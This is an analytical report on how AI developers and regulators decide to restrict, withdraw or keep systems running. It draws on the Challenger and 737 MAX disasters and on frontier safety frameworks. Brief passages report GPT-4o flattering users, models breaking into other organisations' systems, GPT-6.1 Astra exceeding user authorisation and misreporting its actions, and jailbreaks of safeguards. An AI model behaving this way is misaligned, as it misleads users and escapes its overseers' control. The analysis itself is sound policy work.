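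The argument fails when every developer uses it. Suppose four developers sell models with the same flaw, the flaw is certainly severe, and an attacker needs only one of the models to do $400 million of damage. A developer that restricts its model alone spends $5 million and prevents nothing, because attackers move to the other three. If all four restrict their models, they spend $20 million in total and prevent $320 million of harm. Each developer's reasoning is correct, but the public is far worse off if they all follow it. Mengesha describes this as a collective action problem, because many people benefit from caution while the few who have to slow down bear the costs. The same problem affects safety rules that let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival does without them, which Mengesha calls a relaxation of commitments.

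Risk can also build up gradually. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the models already available, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. After ten such releases, the risk is 63% higher than at the start.

A marginal-risk argument is therefore stronger coming from a single company than from a government that could restrict all four models at once. The government should count all the harm that restricting them together would prevent. But it still has to account for models it cannot restrict, including published weights and services run from other countries.

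### Who has to prove what

When people can't agree on p, they often argue instead about whether critics must show that the system is dangerous or the operator must show that it is safe. Whoever bears this burden of proof will usually lose when the evidence is thin.

Either rule is expensive when taken to an extreme. If critics had to be 95% certain, the developer in the example would leave the system running at p = 90%, accepting an expected loss of $360 million to avoid the $30 million cost of withdrawal. If the operator had to prove the system safe beyond doubt, which no operator of a general-purpose model could do, the developer would spend $30 million on withdrawal even at p = 0.1%, when the expected harm is only $400,000.

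The expected-loss calculation suggests that a precaution that causes a small loss should require much less evidence than one that causes a large loss. A critic should have to show that the chance of a severe flaw is above about 1.6% to have the system restricted, and above 31% to have it withdrawn. In two well-documented engineering disasters, decision-makers asked for much more evidence than this before they would take a precaution.

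### Challenger

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, advised NASA to wait. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings between the booster's segments too stiff to seal the joints in time. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol recommended not launching below that temperature.

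The engineers' evidence was suggestive but incomplete. Hot gas had leaked past the seals most badly on the coldest flight, but Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, acknowledged in testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the next worst leak had come on one of the warmest. He said the data were inconclusive but suggested that cold increased the risk, and the forecast temperature was far outside anyone's experience. The engineer Roger Boisjoly couldn't put numbers on his concern when someone asked him to.

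Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, did not accept the recommendation. He later explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. His colleague George Hardy said that he was appalled by Thiokol's advice, but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

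Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who had first presented the advice to wait, told the commission that his company normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening it had to show that it was not ready, and, he said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Boisjoly described the meeting similarly. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, but the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

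Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have met this burden, because five of the seals held that day and a prediction that they would all fail would have been wrong. Brian Russell, another Thiokol manager on the call, similarly says in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that the engineers were claiming the cold significantly increased the risk, but they would have had to show that the launch was going to fail.

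The 24 successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Twenty-four flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight, by the calculation behind the rule of three. That upper bound did not apply to this launch, because none of the earlier flights had launched in such cold. Waiting for warmer weather would have taken time and money, but a failure could kill the crew, so a probability of failure much smaller than 12% would have justified a delay.

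### How a warning sign becomes normal

NASA had known about damage to the seals for years. In July 1985, after finding evidence that a main seal had failed on an earlier flight, it formally restricted further launches. Mulloy then waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and the senior officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, told the commission that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly. As a result, the damage never entered the system for tracking anomalies from one flight to the next.

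The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. People notice that something departs from what the design allows, accept it once because nothing terrible happens, and then treat it as normal, so the next departure seems small. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because each decision has the previous one as a precedent. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, describes engineers who worried about the joints in the 1970s but became satisfied after improvements and many successful tests.

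The same thing happened with the shuttle's external fuel tank. The tank was required to shed no debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris damaged the shuttle Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and that workers had to replace more than 300 of its heat-protecting tiles. Flights continued, and seven more people died in 2003 after a piece of foam from the tank broke Columbia's wing.

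Normalisation can be difficult to distinguish from learning, since a record of harmless failures sometimes does show that a system has a margin of safety. One test is whether anybody can explain why the failures did no harm, and whether that explanation still applies. Thiokol had an explanation, because its O-rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out of them, but those tests took place at ordinary temperatures. A developer might notice that ten reported jailbreaks led to no known injury and conclude that fixing the eleventh can wait. That record would be reassuring if the model could not produce anything dangerous, but it would be very weak evidence about next month if the jailbreaks had just not reached anyone with both the skill and the motive to use them.

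### The Boeing 737 MAX

Officials in the Challenger case had to decide whether to launch, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX was already in service around the world when Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Eight days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. It also decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software.

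In December, the FAA estimated that without a redesign, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its life of about 30 years, even with the directive in force. The estimate appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the estimated risk exceeded the agency's own guideline. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

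The FAA's estimate covered 30 years, but the agency expected a fix by July 2019, so the more relevant figure was the risk until then. The published numbers allow a rough calculation. The estimate assumed 4,800 aircraft, which would fly for 144,000 aircraft-years over 30 years, so fifteen crashes is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet reached 387 aircraft by March 2019, and that many flying for the seven months from December to July would add up to about 226 aircraft-years. On these assumptions, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%, with four or five expected deaths. Someone could see that figure and think the interim risk was small, although few passengers would knowingly have accepted it.

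The figure also depended heavily on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. If one in ten had failed, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 20%. There was evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft, while FAA guidance allowed four. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to wait for the redesign by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them, but this defense rested on the assumption that most needed checking.

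On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. It was the model's second crash. By 12 March, regulators in China, Britain, France, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft because of the similarity between the crashes. The FAA required more proof. That evening its acting head said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that the other regulators had supplied no data to justify it. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the agency had received preliminary flight data on 11 March but had trouble interpreting it. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, after Boeing showed that the two flights had followed similar paths and physical evidence from the site pointed to MCAS.

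The delay did not prevent a grounding, which lasted 20 months until the FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, according to the agency's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The two crashes killed 346 people, and Boeing lost billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*. The US transport department's inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as groundings, and check whether its numerical risk guidelines still met its needs, as the news site HSToday reports. A written procedure might not have changed the decision in December 2018, but it would have clarified who accepted the risk and why.

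### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Both cases are subject to a selection effect, because official inquiries investigate disasters and seldom examine the occasions when an engineer raised a concern, managers carried on and nothing happened. The cases show that demanding proof of danger can be fatal, but not how often a warning like Boisjoly's is correct.

The probability of harm from an AI system can also jump when news of a flaw gets out, because an attacker who hears about a jailbreak will try to use it. Publicity does not make an O-ring more likely to fail, and a calculation based on flight hours assumes a fairly steady rate. Harm from AI can be harder to notice, too. A plane crash is obvious within minutes, but somebody who uses a chatbot to plan an attack may leave no visible trace for months. A quiet period after a jailbreak is therefore less reassuring than one after a repair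 to an aircraft.

Marginal risk has no close equivalent in aviation. Grounding a dangerous aircraft moves its passengers to other aircraft, most of which have long safety records. Withdrawing an AI model can move honest users and attackers to a competitor's model that nobody has tested as thoroughly.

Other differences favour early action on AI. The developer of a hosted model can often turn off a feature or block a category of requests within hours, and restore it just as quickly. The FAA had fewer choices because an airline can't turn off part of a flight-control system and keep flying as normal. When a restriction does little harm and is easy to reverse, there is less reason to demand strong evidence before imposing it. Developers lose this advantage once they publish a model's weights, because they can't withdraw them from use.

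### Caution and continued use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model the same disagreement for AI in general. In their model, a technology raises productivity but may cause serious harm through misuse, and society learns about the danger over time. They find that gradual adoption is best. If the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when progress is faster, because a more powerful technology can do more damage. This supports keeping doubtful systems out of the most sensitive uses while evidence accumulates.

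Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, delay also postpones the discovery of harms, and faster adoption can be better. The argument for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it.

The two models describe how a technology is adopted across an economy, so neither can settle whether a developer should withdraw a particular product. But the difference between them is useful for that decision. Once someone has reported a specific jailbreak, testers can study it in a laboratory, and they learn little more by leaving the public exposed to it. Gans's argument applies better to failures that nobody has thought of yet, such as an agent that behaves strangely in an unusual office, because real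 use may be the only way to find them.

Mengesha thinks societies are probably investing too little in preventing harm from AI, but that prevention will sometimes fail and institutions should agree on their responses beforehand. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and weighing the benefits of any further freedom against the risks of less human oversight. Operators can follow this advice without estimating how likely the system is to go wrong. For example, a company could keep using an agent to prepare invoices without letting it send payments, and grant that permission later if the evidence of its robustness improved.

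## What do developers' own safety rules require, and who decides?

Several large AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules that bases a model's safeguards, and decisions about training and releasing it, on its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. A framework can settle in advance some of the arguments about evidence and cost that would otherwise start when somebody reports a flaw. In practice, the frameworks deal mostly with release and leave most decisions about systems already in use to the company's managers.

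### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It lists four situations that call for stronger protection:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could stand in for the few experts who are able to develop new kinds.
- A model has so much access and independence that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
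- A model could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

None of the four is specific to cyber attacks. Anthropic also guards against those, for example with its classifiers for Fable 5, but the policy doesn't define how good at hacking a model must be before it needs such protection.

The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do in each situation from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On known weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, red-teaming and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding, asking each developer to make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic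 expects to meet that standard for known weapons, but it does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Its specialists write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

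Ordinarily, nobody outside management has to agree, but there are some checks on the two people who sign. At least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. The trust can also demand an external review of a Risk Report.

### A threshold that no test could settle

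Getting from a measurement to a decision can take a lot of judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

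Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), since each year's gain multiplies the last.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold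 had not been crossed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found that benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This range is consistent with acceleration well below or well above the threshold.

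On 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. That rule makes sense because the research behind an acceleration has already happened by the time it shows up in benchmark scores.

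Crossing this threshold brings forward a list of planned measures but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or withdraw anything. One measure is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Another is to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in Anthropic's reward programmes combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a version of that goal as completed in October, after the company compared an automated red-teaming system with reward programmes for its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic judged its own success, and the result doesn't cover its other safeguards.

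Once a model crosses the threshold, any Risk Report that covers it must also undergo external review if the report omits information a reader would need to check its conclusions. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical level if it could create unprecedented ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for those at the Critical level, because a Critical model could do harm before any customer has access to it.

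A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in more than one way. One is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Like Anthropic with its research threshold, OpenAI had to judge uncertain evidence and act on that judgement.

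OpenAI's staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior employees, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and may accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI planned to publish both kinds of report with each model launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

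OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had tightened some practices. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes new monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, the important question is whether the new framework makes such emergency measures permanent. Managers can drop a practice they adopted in a crisis more easily than a published rule.

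In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this reason unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The newer document, however, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, probably because of the legal requirements.

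### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

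xAI's framework of August 2025 came closer to a simple pass mark. To deploy a system, the company required that it answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests in its tests. A number like this is easy to check and hard to argue with, but it can give false comfort, because attackers can try again.

| Company and version | What leads to stronger safeguards | Who decides on release | How competitors can affect the decision |
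|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds, assessed by argument as well as tests | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The duty to delay depends on competitors' progress and safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | High or Critical capability in any of three areas | Chief executive or delegate, on advice; the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI may lower its requirements if overall risk does not rise |
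| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels in several areas | A corporate governance body reviews the safety case | Adopting the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, but objects that they sort dangers into separate categories. A cyber attack that disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems and a model that copied itself to outside computers but could not improve itself would each fall between two of these categories.

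### Rules for a model already in use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not require the company to restrict or withdraw a deployed model. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could immediately provide, the company first had to try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or sending requests in a risky field to a weaker model. If those did not reduce the risk enough, it had to withdraw the model, replace it with one below the capability threshold, and wait until the safeguards were ready. The February 2026 rewrite removed these requirements.

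The current policy affects deployed models mainly through the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A report can therefore prompt a decision to stop deploying a model. But if someone discovers a jailbreak the week after a report is published, the next report might not come for months. The policy requires extra analyses between reports when a new model is significantly more capable or more dangerous than those Anthropic has already assessed, but not when an old model's safeguards turn out to be weaker than expected.

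The promise about classifiers has a similar gap. If a new attack showed that Anthropic's classifiers had become less robust than the first Constitutional Classifiers, the company would be breaking that promise. The policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic would then have to switch off the model or limit it to vetted users, or could keep selling it while engineers worked on a fix.

Anthropic is free to do any of these. Version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, made explicit that the company may pause development or deployment even when the policy doesn't require it, which Anthropic describes as a clarification of what was already true. In October 2024, the company also published plans for responding to jailbreaks, which it called non-binding. It would retrain and test its classifiers against the new technique. If it couldn't patch the weakness immediately, it would change the model's instructions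 to reinforce its safety limits and have people handle the difficult cases. The plans don't mention withdrawing the model.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a section on detecting, investigating and mitigating critical safety incidents and reporting them to outsiders. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provides for updating a safety case after release, using new red-teaming results and new thinking about threats, and for updating the safeguards. Neither procedure sets a fixed trigger for withdrawing a system.

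xAI addressed withdrawal more directly. Under its August 2025 framework, if it determined that leaving a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophic event, it could shut the system down temporarily while it developed a more targeted response. This gave managers a clear option to stop but didn't oblige them to use it, and the condition was so severe that an ordinary jailbreak would rarely meet it.

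Companies have reason to avoid a rule requiring them to withdraw a product after any jailbreak, since a minor trick could then take it offline. But they can commit to steps short of withdrawal, as Anthropic did with its interim measures. Without such a commitment, managers have to decide what a failure means just when stopping would cost them most.

### When a competitor is less careful

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped that pledge, and none of the four later revisions restored it. The company cites a collective action problem like the one in the example of four developers with the same flaw. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will determine how fast AI develops, and the careful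 one will lose influence and the ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. It must delay if it has developed or is about to develop a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them, and delay until it does. If even one of them lacks strong safeguards, neither duty applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

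Anthropic's policy makes it somewhat harder to justify going ahead by pointing to competitors. If the company relies partly on that argument when it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk, it has to publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from what is already available.

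OpenAI's older clause, in its April 2025 framework, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The last condition would still allow a large reduction if the competitor had almost no safeguards.

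Critics of Anthropic's change disagree about how much the company gave up. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily have got the impression that the company could not back out of its commitments.

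Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replies that people relied on that impression. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it broke the pledge in practice, but thinks the company still broke promises and that developers and governments will now find it harder to trust one another. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because it rests on flexible arguments and the company can change it at any time.

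GovAI takes a position between them. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise a company won't keep, and it values the Risk Reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

Karnofsky is right that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. But Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press ahead, has not yet arisen. It gave up a definite restraint to prepare for that possibility, when it could have kept the pledge and added a narrow exception. The exception would have required Anthropic to show that the situation had occurred before lowering its standards, roughly as OpenAI promises to do.

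In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that unilateral steps still have a role because job candidates and customers notice one company's good practices, which puts pressure on others. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also proposes legislation that would bind careless developers as well and include risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of progress.

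### Decisions about use inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and sometimes never release it. Outsiders usually hear much less about this internal use. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the most capable one estimated on average, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. These are self-reports, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

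Anthropic's policy covers internal models only in part. A Risk Report must include an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model's risks of sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this applies to any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has already analysed publicly. Because the 30 days start at that determination, employees could use the model for some time before the public learned of its risks.

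Anthropic can decide to start using a model internally between reports, in which case it explains the decision in the next one. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the review before internal deployment, on monitoring employees' use of models, and on sandboxing. This is more than a promise to be careful, although outsiders can't tell from a procedure alone how often it has stopped anything.

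Internal use of AI models needs its own rules, as OpenAI's experience shows. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. In September 2025, Google DeepMind had already extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

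The public learns most of what happens inside these companies from the companies themselves or from the few outsiders they let in. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

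## What has moved developers to withdraw, restrict or restore a system?

Since frontier safety frameworks leave so much to managers, the best guide to how developers decide is what they have done. Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withdrew, limited or held back models without a government order. Some of these decisions followed mainly from tests or a model's behavior, and others mainly from complaints. Companies choose which reasons to publish, and they may leave out pressures they would rather not admit to.

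### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it sometimes fed their anger or encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings while training the update. People often rate agreeable answers highly, and the new reward weakened the main one, which had limited flattery.

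Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gave some users the update while others kept the old version, those with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm this. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' reactions had convinced it that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The examples of absurd praise that users were posting put OpenAI under public pressure, but they were also evidence of the problem.

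A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistaken decision to release the update, because the people rating the model were the ones it flattered. OpenAI should have given the testers' vague doubts more weight, since delaying a routine update by a week or two does little harm. It has since promised that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement.

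### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the version after it

OpenAI had much clearer warnings about GPT-6 Astra. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, and on 1 September it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model, first to selected organisations. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version for everyone else refuses advanced hacking requests.

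This let OpenAI sell most of Astra's capabilities while withholding those that worried it most. The approach is a reasonable response to misuse, but a weaker one to a model that exceeds its instructions, as Astra did in UK AISI's simulations.

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of that second problem. On 28 September, the company said that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The doubts were about whether the model stayed within what a user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

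Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release the model. Six days earlier, it had unveiled another model, GPT-6 Sol, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article. But KTVU lists a series of incidents since July in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google turned out to have broken into other organisations' systems. Another break-in by a newly released model would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation. Its reputation and the test results were both reasons to hold the model back, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the test results alone would have been enough.

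Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but disliked how much it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that outsiders needed a way to find out how such decisions are made, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the cause of the failures. That warning would apply to any better scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, the later version that UK AISI had tested by December.

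Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he accepted that the published information did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. His comparison leaves out the harder case of a system that is already in use and that people depend on.

### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said that it would, for now, give only a restricted group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. The AFP report in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), gives safety as the reason. According to KTVU, Google had recently disclosed that Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. It made the disclosure on 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about the incident.

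OpenAI's decision may have made Google's easier, because a developer loses fewer customers by waiting if its main rival is waiting too. Any such effect was short-lived. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

The protection from restricting access also depends on keeping unvetted people out. Freedom Bunker reports that members of a Discord chat group got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the first day of its restricted release in April 2026. If that is right, a developer shouldn't assume that only vetted customers have the model, though a vetted release is still safer than a public one.

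### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several kinds of delay in one essay, and news reports often treated them as the same. One is a pause on the general release of new frontier models, which has postponed some launches. Anthropic had found that its classifiers for detecting misuse were, in Amodei's words, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in full in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause depends on improving the classifiers, and Amodei set no end date. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

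The other delay is to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Johnson first describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the training delay from the release delay. Smaller research projects continue during the training delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

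Neither delay took away anything customers already had. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic's current models remain available. A developer can consistently keep selling one model while holding back a more capable one that would rely on the same classifiers, because a jailbreak of the stronger model would give an attacker more. But if the classifiers are found to be too weak for the next model, the developer also has reason to recheck whether they are good enough for the current one, particularly if the two are close in capability.

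Anthropic was under commercial and moral pressure at the time. It had listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement, and new shareholders generally expect new products. On the other side, several prominent safety researchers had left in recent months, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

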